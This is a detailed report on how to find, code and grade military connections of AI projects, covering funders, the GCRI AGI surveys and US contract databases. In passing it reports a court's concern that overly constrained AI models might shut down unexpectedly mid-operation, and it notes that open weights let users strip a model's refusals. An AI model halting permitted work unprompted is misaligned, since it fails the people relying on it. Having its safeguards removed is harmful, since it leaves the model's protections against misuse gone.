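# Military connections of AI research projects: how to find them, and what they mean for openness, safety practice and oversight

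## Why anyone asks whether an AI project has military ties

A military connection, or military tie, is a documented link between a group that develops artificial intelligence (AI) and a military body. The group may be part of a military organisation, receive military funding, sell to a military or work with one in some other way. In this report, "AI project" means any group that develops AI, whether it is a university team, a company or a division of a company.

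Military ties are common in AI research. Military agencies have funded it since the 1960s, and in the United States the defence budget is a main source of research money in general. The Department of Defense (also known as the Pentagon, and called the Department of War by the Trump administration) received 41.1% of federal appropriations for research and development in fiscal year 2022, according to Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a guide for congressional staff. So a tie on its own is weak evidence of anything. Its meaning depends on who pays, for what, and under which conditions.

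### Three questions

People ask whether an AI project has military ties partly because they fear where advanced AI could lead. Some projects aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) recorded the military connections of such projects because earlier writers had warned that nations might pursue AGI for military dominance. In such a race, each project has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first, although all of them would be better off if everyone took care. Military funding could be an early sign that a state has entered such a race, but it could equally mean that a professor needed money to support doctoral students, and much of the work of assessment is telling these cases apart.

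A project with military ties is not necessarily less open than others. A university team on a military research grant may publish as freely as its neighbours, while a company with no military customer may publish nothing for commercial reasons. People tend to assume that ties reduce openness, without checking, because armed forces keep secrets. Experts also disagree about whether more openness is better, so a finding that military-linked projects share less would reassure some readers and alarm others. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a continuing dispute between the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Goertzel favours open-source development because he distrusts the influence of large corporations. Bostrom argues that open code could be more dangerous because it gives every competitor the same starting point and so makes the race closer.

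Military ties also raise questions about safety and oversight, which became much more concrete in 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that contract papers showed the Pentagon had wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. Developers rely on refusals to keep their models from helping with harmful acts, so a customer who wants very few refusals wants a change to a safety measure.

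The Pentagon, as the customer, also has a safety argument. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from military contracts. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The Pentagon fears that kind of shutdown, while Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and fears that a model will carry on when it should stop.

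Outsiders can hardly weigh such claims without documents, which are difficult to get. The news organisation The Intercept had to sue before the government handed over the papers behind these deals. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

### The military bodies that recur

The same few names recur in acknowledgements, contract notices and press releases. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States founded after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. DARPA funds research until someone has shown that an idea can work, then leaves partners to turn the result into equipment. Each programme manager defines a programme and directs outside teams from universities, companies and government. Besides multi-year programmes, the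 agency funds small "seedling" projects on ideas that hardly anyone believes in yet, and offers prizes of up to $10 million. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. DARPA counts both stealth technology and the internet among its results, so its name on a paper gives little indication of how the work will eventually be used.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) manages the US Navy's basic, applied and advanced research. Defense One (2026) put its budget at roughly $3 billion a year and reported that the Trump administration was moving military research spending away from basic science, an ONR speciality, and towards applied work. The office's goals include AI that gives its answers in a way commanders can understand.

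The Office of Naval Research (ONR) gives much of its support for universities as grants. It defines a defence grant as support for a public purpose authorised by law, where the main aim is not to acquire property or services for the department's own direct use and the department does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. Under a procurement contract, by contrast, the department pays for a product or service because it wants it.

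The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is newer, and it is closer to a buyer than to a funder of science. Its job is to get the department to adopt data, analytics and AI, in its own words, "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Its *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) describes a "commercial-first approach", in which the department takes technology that companies have already developed and adapts it to military problems.

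China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does much of its research in its own institutes. The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing studies military theory and, since a reorganisation in 2017, defence technology, including AI. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha trains officers and runs large laboratories in computing and other fields. Both pay for their own scientists and facilities, and their scientists also write papers with colleagues at civilian universities. A Chinese tie may therefore show up as a shared author or laboratory, where an American one would show up as a grant number. The PLA also buys from companies and universities through a separate channel with its own records.

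### From basic research to a finished model

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending by type of work and gives each type a numbered code. Lower numbers mean the work is further from use in the field. Sargent reproduces the official definitions, and a more recent guide by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, lists the same codes.

Basic research (code 6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". A clear example is the Office of Naval Research programme on how machines interpret visual data and how one or several software agents perceive and plan. According to the office's *Machine Learning Reasoning and Intelligence*, the work doesn't need a direct link to naval problems but should have some potential for future use.

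Applied research (6.2) looks for the means to meet "a recognized and specific need", without yet building a particular system. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds application-driven work on visual data separately, under automated image understanding. A team that studies how a machine can learn to recognise any object from a few pictures is doing basic research. If the same team takes money to find out whether the method could pick out small boats in poor light, it has moved to applied research. One call for proposals may cover both kinds, as ONR's *Science of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does, so a programme's title does not always show which kind of research a project is doing.

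The next stage is prototyping. Under code 6.3, which the Pentagon calls advanced technology development, teams build components and trial versions and test them in the field or in simulation. Code 6.4 covers the evaluation of prototype systems in a realistic operating environment. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies are an example of prototyping in the ordinary sense, whichever budget line paid for them. The companies agreed to build trial versions of AI tools for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics. Biddle writes that these became the basis of tools now used on the department's classified networks.

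A developer can sell a finished model to the military without doing any research for the military. The developer has already built the model for the general market, and the military pays for access. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, in August 2026. Staff there use the models much as office workers elsewhere do. The suppliers have tuned the portal's versions for government, so they differ somewhat from those on the general market.

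These categories give a rough measure of how far a project is from military operations. But basic research does not always stay basic. Its official definition mentions "new and improved military functional capabilities" as a possible outcome, and people who object to all defence funding can fairly point to that. The codes also suggest that each project moves in stages from science to product with military funding, whereas the leading AI companies developed their models with commercial money and began working with the military late in that process. A company that has never held a defence research grant can therefore be much closer to military operations than a university group that DARPA has funded for thirty years.

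*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald et al., 2020), which updated a survey by Baum (2017), found identifiable military ties at only nine of 72 AGI projects. These ties were mostly for basic research, often as funding to American universities. But since July 2025 the leading American laboratories have held defence contracts. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Anthropic, which had signed a contract in 2025, is now the exception among the leading laboratories.

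### Papers, code and weights

Openness also covers at least three things. A project with open papers publishes its methods and results where anyone can read them. A project with open code lets anyone download the programs it has written. A project with open weights lets anyone download the numbers that a model acquires in training, which determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines.

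A project can be open in one of these ways and closed in the others. In 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on its language model GPT-3 but did not release the weights. A company may also release weights but withhold the code and data used to produce them. Even a project that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted as open-source may share little of its code, because they required only that some of its AGI-related code be available for download.

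A published paper allows a specialist to judge the method, and published code allows others to repeat the work or build on it. With the weights, a user can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, all without the developer's knowledge. An army can therefore download an open model and use it without a contract, payment or any contact with the developer. Openness can thus increase the military use of a model while leaving no tie for an outsider to find.

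Secrecy can also be selective. A company might withhold the version of a model that it adapted for classified networks but still publish papers about the public version. Anyone asking whether military ties make a project "less open" needs to specify which kind of openness they mean, because two people could give opposite answers about the same company and both be right.

### Who needs an answer, and where they go wrong

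Several kinds of reader have a practical use for this information, and they tend to make different mistakes. A foundation that prefers not to fund military-linked work will search for ties, find none and record that none exist. A search that finds nothing seldom proves that, so the right entry is usually "unspecified", which means that the public record does not settle the matter. A university ethics board knows about the tie from the grant application, but it is likely to infer the purpose of the research from the source of the money. The board would do better to ask which kind of research the money is for and what conditions come with it.

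Journalists are most likely to make mistakes with large numbers. Each of the July 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million, which a journalist could easily report as the Pentagon paying a company $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may pay under a contract. The obligation, which is the amount the government has committed so far, can be a small fraction of the ceiling.

A contract sets out what a company must deliver and perhaps what the customer may do with it, but it does not record what the customer then did. Legislators therefore cannot rely on the contract alone to learn how the military uses AI tools. In a July 2026 letter to the Pentagon, the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic US senator, complained that the department was not telling Congress and the public how it uses the tools (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

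Researchers choosing an employer often have little to go on except the news, and news coverage tends to focus on conflict. Protests by technology workers have created the impression of an industry at odds with the Pentagon. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey of AI professionals by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined whether the protesters were typical. Researchers are most likely to go wrong by judging a company's work from its latest public dispute. Anthropic's models, for example, were so embedded in classified systems that the Pentagon was still moving the last tenth of that work to other suppliers in September 2026, more than six months after its break with the company, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Someone who had heard only of Anthropic's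 lawsuit might suppose that the company had always kept its distance from the military.

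## Deciding what counts as a military tie

Counting military ties requires a written rule for recognising one. Social scientists apply such a rule by reading what people have written about each case and putting the case in a category, which they call coding. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, has done this twice for projects that aim to build AGI. Baum did the first survey alone in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues tightened the rules and repeated the survey in 2020, and they printed the evidence for their codes in an appendix so that anyone can check their decisions. Some of those decisions look odd, and they help show what a better rule would have to cover.

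### How the surveys found their projects

Baum found 45 projects by searching 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, then running keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. For the 2020 edition, Fitzgerald and colleagues also used Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had any public activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. They didn't require evidence of progress, because the work might be happening in private.

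The second survey found 72 active projects, only 33 of which had appeared in the first. Of the other 39, 26 were found only through the new search methods. Many of the 39 had already existed in 2017, so the second survey revised the count for that year from 45 to at least 70.

The revision substantially lowers the percentage of projects with known military ties. All nine of the projects with known ties in 2020 were already on Baum's list, so the wider search added 39 projects but no ties. For 2017, the same ten ties make up 22% of the original 45 projects but only 14% of the revised 70. The percentage fell because the researchers had looked in places where small companies list themselves, not because any project had broken with the military. A reader who sees a falling percentage in this kind of survey should check whether the number of ties fell or the list of projects grew.

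### The three codes

To find ties, Fitzgerald and colleagues ran keyword searches on project websites and the wider internet, and read the acknowledgements in recent papers. They then gave each project one of three codes:

- **Yes**, if the project was based in a military organisation, received military funding or collaborated with a military in some other way.
- **No**, if the project stated that it did not collaborate with militaries.
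- **Unspecified**, if they could not reach a definite judgement.

A project was coded "yes" if it had any military link, however small, even if the link did not involve AGI or the military had no use for the work in mind. The aim was to capture the whole range of relationships between militaries and AGI projects, and ties were so rare that a narrower rule would have left little to describe. A broad rule also means coders don't have to guess a funder's intentions, which public documents seldom reveal. But it makes a "yes" hard to interpret without the evidence behind it.

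Nine projects were coded "yes", two "no" and 61 "unspecified". Most of the nine are cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how a mind is organised.

| Project | Host | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | Office of Naval Research funding, reported in a 2016 paper; five US military bodies on a list of 110 collaborating institutions |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
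| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company in Texas | A $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | Navy funding for an earlier system, IDA, which the Navy used to distribute jobs |
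| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A paper written jointly with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | Funding from the Army, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research |
| Soar | University of Michigan and its spin-off company, SoarTech | SoarTech's customers include DARPA and the research laboratories of the Air Force, Army and Navy |

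Cyc and Soar are the main exceptions to the pattern of basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues regard the military uses of both as largely tactical, meaning that they slightly improve what armed forces can already do.

The table shows that a "yes" can mean very different things. SoarTech advertises military applications on its website, while the Chinese brain-inspired intelligence centre had co-written a paper. Joint papers generally did not count in the survey's column on partner institutions, where the authors listed none for the Chinese centre although it often published with others. Similarly, they judged ACT-R's list of 110 collaborators too out of date to establish any active partner, because it included people who had moved on, but still cited the five military names on it as evidence of a military tie. This is consistent with a rule that any military link counts, but someone who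 reads only the summary figures would not guess that a military tie required less evidence than an ordinary partnership.

The survey reports ten projects with military ties in 2017 but names only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA (at Singapore's defence research laboratory), Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The total of ten is probably right, and the missing project is almost certainly Cyc. Ten fits the survey's count of nine for 2020, because three of the 2017 projects with ties had become inactive by then and two Chinese projects had gained ties. Cyc is on the 2020 list but is not one of the two that gained ties, and its entry has no note of a changed code.

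### Why "no" is so hard to establish

One document is enough to prove a tie, but to prove that no tie exists, a coder would have to rule out every grant, contract, shared employee and joint paper, including any that are secret. The broad definition makes this harder because it adds more kinds of link to rule out.

In the first survey, Baum accepted a "no" if the whole project could be scanned and no military tie was found. Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped this option because scanning an entire project was too difficult. Two Swedish projects, Animats and Alice in Wonderland, therefore went from "no" to "unspecified", although nobody had found a tie at either.

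The two remaining cases of "no" are weaker than they look. One is AERA, a project in Iceland whose leader, Kristinn Thórisson, criticises military AI in the ethics policy of an affiliated institute. The survey's rule for "no" required a statement that the project does not work with militaries, and criticism of military AI is not quite the same. OpenCog, an open-source project, had also expressed concern about military AGI, but the survey classified it as "unspecified".

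The other is the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium whose European Union funding may be spent only on civil purposes. According to the survey, a "no" was practical only for certain smaller projects, yet this was one of the four largest it listed, with 140 participating institutions. The funding condition applies only to work paid for with the European money, so it cannot show that none of the institutions was also doing related work for a defence ministry. Under a rule that counts any link, such work might have been enough for a "yes".

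"None found", with the date and a list of the sources searched, would usually be a more accurate entry than "no". This would also help to sort the 61 "unspecified" projects, which vary widely. For AGI Brain, a small project in Iran, the survey has no military information. For Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, it records that both founders had served in the military and had written about AGI as a possible military technology. An Air Force Institute of Technology student had used Numenta's HTM system in a 2008 thesis. These details don't prove a tie, but they would help a reader decide which of the 61 to investigate first.

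### What 61 unknowns do to a percentage

The survey's headline figure is that nine of 72 projects, or 12.5%, have identifiable military connections. This is the lowest share that fits the data, since it assumes that none of the unspecified projects has a tie. The highest share assumes that all of them do. In general, if *y* projects are coded "yes" and *u* are unspecified out of a total of *N*, then the true share lies between

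*y / N* and *(y + u) / N*.

Here the share is between 9/72 and 70/72, or 12.5% and 97%. The gap is the share of unspecified cases, 61/72, or about 85 percentage points. These limits depend on the settled codes being correct, but not on any assumption about the unspecified cases.

If the unknowns are dropped, nine of the 11 settled cases, or 82%, have ties. This is not a useful estimate of how common ties are, because a "yes" is much easier to establish than a "no". Suppose that 18 of the 72 projects really had ties, that the searchers found half of them, and that only two of the other 54 projects gave the coders grounds for a "no". The survey would then report nine "yes" and two "no", exactly as it did, with a true share of 25%. Now suppose that 36 projects had ties, that the searchers found only a quarter of them, and that two of the other projects again gave grounds for a "no". The survey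 would report the same result, but the true share would be 50%.

Fitzgerald and colleagues think that many of the 61 projects probably have no military ties, because they don't work on military applications and are not at the kind of institution, such as an American university, that tends to have such ties. This seems reasonable for a one-person project on GitHub, and it suggests that the true share is nearer the bottom of the range than the top, though it is still a judgement rather than a finding.

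Eight of the 72 projects were based wholly or partly at American universities. Six of these had military ties and the other two, both at Temple University, were unspecified, so the true share for this group must be between 75% and 100%. Of the other 64 projects, three were marked "yes", two "no" and 59 unspecified, so their share could be anywhere from 5% to 97%. The survey therefore shows that military ties were normal among American university projects working on AGI, a pattern Baum had already noticed in 2017, but it shows almost nothing about companies. Academics routinely thank their funders in print, whereas private companies don't routinely do the same for their customers, so these figures don't establish that universities were closer to the military than companies were.

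The easiest way to narrow the range would be to investigate a random sample of the unspecified projects by searching contract records and writing to the people in charge. If two out of 20 had ties, the best estimate would be about six among the 61, which would bring the total to about 15 of the 72 projects, or 21%. The margin of error with a sample of 20 would be wide, but far narrower than 85 percentage points.

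### What the surveys could not see

The calculation above applies only to projects on the list, and the list also has gaps. The researchers used public sources and searched mainly in English, so they were more likely to miss projects that publish only in Chinese or Russian, along with any mention of those projects' military partners.

They also left out most work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which is the method behind today's leading models. They listed a deep-learning project only if its stated goal was to build AGI, as with OpenAI and DeepMind. They did this because there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and including them all would have dominated the list. They acknowledged that if AGI could come from these techniques, the field would look substantially different from the one they described.

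Excluding companies without an AGI project matters more now than it did in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project at Amazon and found none, so their survey did not code Amazon for military ties. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) names Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, along with NVIDIA, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, among eight companies with agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A survey of organisations that say they are building AGI can miss the ones that supply the chips and data centres, and these may have the larger military contracts.

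Surveys miss some projects that only become public later. The 2020 survey identified six that had been active in 2017 but did not yet have a public website, among them Mindtrace in Britain and Olbrain in India. The authors inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020. Adding six unknowns to the list would barely change the range, which would run from 11.5% to 97%. But the estimate of six is based on projects that eventually went public, so it doesn't account for those that never will, such as a secret military programme.

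### Was any military pursuing AGI?

Based on these data, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that the public record indicates that no military was then pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They added that a military might be doing so in secret. GCRI is more careful in its own summary of the survey, stating that the data show "no indication" of such a pursuit. The difference matters because finding no sign of a programme is good evidence against it only if the programme would probably have left signs.

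How much it means to find no military programme depends on how likely the survey was to detect one. Suppose someone started with a 10% belief that a military was running a large AGI programme. If such a programme had an 80% chance of leaving traces the survey would find, then finding none should reduce the 10% to about 2%. If secrecy cut that chance to 5%, finding none should reduce the 10% only to about 9.5%. The survey is therefore fairly strong evidence against a big, open national effort that recruits at conferences and publishes papers, but very weak evidence against a classified one.

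The authors also argued that the projects and their host institutions were setting the goals, rather than the militaries. Eight of the nine projects with ties stated intellectual goals, such as understanding the mind, and none stated a military one. The argument is plausible for a university group with a Navy grant. But the survey recorded only what the projects had said, and a funder can have a purpose that the people it funds do not share or even know about. The authors mention two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, that never refer to AGI but might be early steps towards it.

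### The same rule in 2026

In 2020 OpenAI and DeepMind were both coded "unspecified", and Anthropic and xAI did not yet exist. Under the same rule, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are each now a "yes", because the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave them awards in July 2025. Google also received one, but that award alone does not settle the code for DeepMind.

Google DeepMind is also a "yes", although the award went to its parent company. Google already had extensive US defence contracts in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues knew about them but judged that they appeared to be unrelated to DeepMind. That reasoning no longer works, because the military is now buying what DeepMind makes. DeepMind develops Gemini, one of the models that Pentagon staff use on the department's internal portal.

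Coding all four "yes" hides the differences between them, and between any of them and a cognitive architecture group with an old Navy grant. The code also doesn't show changes over time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the work on Maven, a military data and targeting system from the company Palantir, had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. Soldiers were using ChatGPT and Grok on it instead, Vincent reported. Anthropic would be a "yes" both before and after the move, because the survey's rule sets no date at which a tie expires. The survey's source for Cyc's terrorism contract was a paper from 2005.

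### When the tie belongs to the parent

As in the DeepMind case, military contracts often belong to an organisation larger than the project. When Fitzgerald and colleagues classified projects' stated goals, they had a written rule not to count statements by a parent organisation. They wrote no such rule for military ties and decided case by case. They classed Uber's AI division, Uber AI Labs, as "unspecified", although Uber had partnered with the Army Research Lab on a flying taxi service. They did the same for Microsoft's research group, because its link to the company's military affairs programme was unclear. But they gave Soar a "yes" because of the customers of a spin-off company, and LIDA a "yes" because of an earlier system.

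These decisions are defensible, since SoarTech was one of Soar's two lead institutions, whereas Uber's flying taxis had no evident connection with its AI research. But the coders needed some principle to reach them, and it would be better to write it down. A workable one is to ask whether money, staff or models pass between the project and the part of the organisation that holds the contract. If a parent company sells the military office software without its AI laboratory's involvement, only the parent has a tie, but if it sells the laboratory's model, both do. Where the public record does not settle the question, the coder should record the tie for the parent and leave the project "unspecified".

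The same principle applies to individuals. One defence department official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and got through work at home far faster than on government systems. Anyone can buy Claude, so this use should not count as an institutional tie unless there is an agreement between the company and a military body.

### Grading a tie

Recording more about each tie would make a "yes" more informative. Six details seem to matter most: the kind of tie, the amount of money involved, the purpose of the work, its level of secrecy, its dates, and which part of the organisation holds the tie. The table below gives these details for LIDA and OpenAI, which both count as a "yes" under the survey's rule. The LIDA entries use the evidence in Fitzgerald and colleagues, and the OpenAI entries draw mainly on the contract papers that Biddle obtained.

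| Field | What to record | LIDA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Housed in a military body, research funding, sale or joint work | Research funding; Navy use of the resulting system | Contract to build prototypes; supply of models to the Pentagon |
| Money | Ceiling, obligation and share of the project's income | Unspecified | Ceiling of $200 million for the July 2025 award |
| Purpose | Basic research, applied research, administration or military operations | Administration: distributing jobs in the Navy | Ranges from logistics to intelligence and warfighting |
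| Secrecy | Public, partly withheld or classified | Public: the group describes the work on its website | Contract papers partly withheld; some of the work is on classified networks |
| Date | First and latest evidence, and whether the tie continues | Past; years unspecified | July 2025 to at least September 2026 |
| Level | Project, predecessor, spin-off, parent or host | Predecessor | The company that develops the models |

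The two profiles have little in common. LIDA's tie is old, open and administrative, and belongs to a system that preceded the present project, while OpenAI's is current and partly secret. The stated aim of the July 2025 contracts was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. Someone deciding whether to work at either place would learn more from any one row of the table than from the original code.

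Any field can still be marked "unspecified", and many will be. The amount of the Navy's funding for IDA might be in old grant records, and the amount obligated on OpenAI's contract has to be looked up separately from the ceiling. Unlike with the three-way code, a gap in one field no longer hides what is known in the others. Each entry also needs its own source, since a document that settles one field may not settle another.

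Adding the fields into a single score would be unwise, because the total would depend on weights that nobody can justify. A large contract for payroll software could score higher than a small one for choosing targets. It is better to select the fields that are relevant to the question being asked. A foundation that refuses to support weapons research needs to know the purpose and the level. Someone who suspects that military money restricts publication needs the secrecy field and the amount, preferably as a share of the project's income. A grant that pays for half a laboratory gives the funder more influence than one that pays for a single student.

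The grades require more judgement than the simple code. Two coders may well disagree about whether a system for military logistics counts as administration or operations. They should work separately on the same set of projects and compare their answers before publishing any totals. If they often disagree about a field, its categories need rewriting.

GCRI appears not to have repeated the survey since 2020, so no edition covers the period when the large AI companies signed their defence contracts. Other groups may have coded military ties by their own rules, but their totals would not be directly comparable with the nine out of 72. Anyone who repeats the survey should keep the old three-way code alongside any new grades and also apply the new rules to the old projects, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did with the 2017 data. Across the seven attributes they studied, 46 entries differed from the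 first survey, and they traced 18 of those differences to changes in their own rules.

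## Searching American contracts and grants

When an American military body pays for AI work, there is usually a record that can show who paid, how much and when. The most efficient order is to collect names, search the award databases, read official announcements and budget papers, and then request any documents that are still missing. But a company can do a lot of military work and barely appear before the last step, because the publication rules have large gaps.

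### Names before databases

Award records give the signing company's legal name, which is often not the name used in the news. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites contracts with both Palantir Technologies Inc. and Palantir USG Inc. It also cites a Navy record for one of Shield AI's drones that is filed under Martin UAV, a company that Shield AI bought. A searcher should therefore list a company's parent, subsidiaries, former names and acquisitions before searching any database.

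The company on the record may also differ from the one doing the work. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, list a 2019 contract with a ceiling of $484 million among Palantir's notable contracts. The prime contractor, the company that signed with the government, was ECS Federal, so a search for Palantir as prime contractor would miss it. Contracts can also change hands. In 2025 the Army moved its contract for augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft to Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous systems. The $139 million the government has obligated on this contract includes money for Microsoft, so a count by current contractor will credit Anduril with some of Microsoft's income.

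Searching for "artificial intelligence" instead of a name works badly. The largest defence contract labelled as AI since fiscal year 2023 was a $117 million contract with ECS, according to Fortune (2024). Palantir's contract to extend access to its Maven targeting system was potentially worth $480 million over five years, but government records didn't label it as AI.

A university team's grants are normally listed under the university's name, because the university receives the money. The record may not include the name of the laboratory that will spend it, so matching a grant to a particular AI project often requires a second source, such as the acknowledgements in the team's papers.

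### The award databases

For many years the main public source on contracts was the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA has been moving the system's functions to another government site, SAM.gov. When it added the contract search there, GSA's *FPDS Modernization Happening on July 25, 2025* (2025) described the results as "available to anyone". Seven months later GSA closed the old search page. According to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026), SAM.gov is now the only authoritative place to search, and users need an account.

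Needing an account is a minor nuisance for someone looking up one company, but the change matters more to people who download thousands of records at a time. The journalist Jack Poulson complained in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the new system ended anonymous access and sharply limited automated requests. The old system's data feed was still working when he wrote in spring 2026, but it was due to close. *FPDS Sunset*, a notice from the data vendor GovSpend to its customers, gave the closing date as 31 July. When GSA updated the official notice, *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, on 11 August, it still put the closure "later in FY 2026", a fiscal year that ended on 30 September. A tool built on the old feed may therefore show no new awards after the summer of 2026, which a user could mistake for a company's withdrawal from military work.

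SAM.gov covers unclassified contract actions above a small-purchase threshold, along with later changes to them. USAspending, also public, covers grants as well as contracts, so it is better for finding a university's ties. However, it omits other transaction agreements, which makes it a poor source for the new AI deals.

### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is a deal, often for a prototype, that an agency makes outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Congress authorised these agreements as a pilot scheme in 1989, to attract partners such as universities that did not usually work with the military, and later extended the scheme to the whole defence department. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Toh and Ayoub from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending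 for Congress. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since ordered the department to buy software by default through these agreements or another fast-track method, so the gap in USAspending will probably widen.

Other transaction agreements do appear in the older procurement database, FPDS. Toh and Ayoub's endnotes link ordinary contracts to USAspending and other transaction agreements to FPDS. GSA closed the FPDS search shortly before their report came out, but they had saved copies of the pages.

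The record numbers in their appendix also make these agreements quick to recognise. The seventh and eighth characters of a Pentagon number give the fiscal year. The ninth is a 9 wherever the notes identify an other transaction agreement, and a letter for an ordinary contract or order. For example, HQ08832590001 is an agreement with Anduril that took effect in December 2024, which falls in fiscal year 2025. If a press release gives a number of this form, searching for it on USAspending is pointless.

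Some of these agreements are with a consortium, a group of organisations that share the work, and the public record may name only the consortium. Toh and Ayoub report that such arrangements sometimes fail to disclose all the partners or how they divide the money, and that the Government Accountability Office found this limits what Congress and taxpayers can know. A company's membership is a reason to look further, but does not prove that it received anything.

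Classified awards leave even less of a public record. Intelligence agencies, several of which are part of the Defense Department, generally do not report their contracts on the public sites. Toh and Ayoub could list a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a start-up called Enabled Intelligence only because the agency had issued a press release. They found no contract number or obligated amount.

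### OpenAI, with numbers

When Poulson checked OpenAI's prototype agreement in spring 2026, the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million, or 1% of the $200 million ceiling. He dates the agreement to mid-June 2025, but it was announced in July, so a searcher who finds both dates might mistake it for two awards.

OpenAI also had a contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The command paid OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training". This was the largest payment to OpenAI in the public federal records, about 75% more than the amount obligated under the well-known $200 million deal. Poulson found only one discussion of the contract written by a person, a LinkedIn post from a procurement analysis company.

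The prototype agreement is the smaller of the two awards by money committed, although its headline value is 57 times the other's. That ceiling shows how far the Pentagon could expand the work without a new agreement, but it is almost no help in judging how much OpenAI depended on military income at the time.

The small contract is also relevant to a public assurance from OpenAI. In a press release on 2 March 2026, the company said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The Cyber Command contract was active that day. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the statement. But Cyber Command and the NSA are closely linked, and Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time.

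The $2 million was the amount obligated when Poulson looked. It may have grown since, because the agreement runs for two years and the Pentagon has widened its scope. Anyone who cites an obligation should check the latest modification to the contract, rather than the first record, and give the date of the search.

OpenAI also has routes to the military besides these two awards. The analyst firm TBR lists several in *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, and Toh and Ayoub add another, a drone project in which OpenAI's model is one part of another company's product.

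| Route | Public figure | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement, 2025 | Ceiling $200 million; about $2 million obligated in spring 2026 | Procurement data, but not USAspending |
| Cyber Command training | $3.5 million | SAM.gov, with an account |
| Government-wide ChatGPT offer through GSA | $1 per agency for a year | Announcements |
| Sales through Amazon Web Services | None | Announcements; any award may name Amazon |
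| Voice control for drone swarms, in an entry led by Applied Intuition | None for OpenAI's part | News reports; any award may name Applied Intuition |

The $1 offer shows that even an accurate price can be a poor guide to how widely a product is used, because a company may charge almost nothing to win users.

### Sales through other companies

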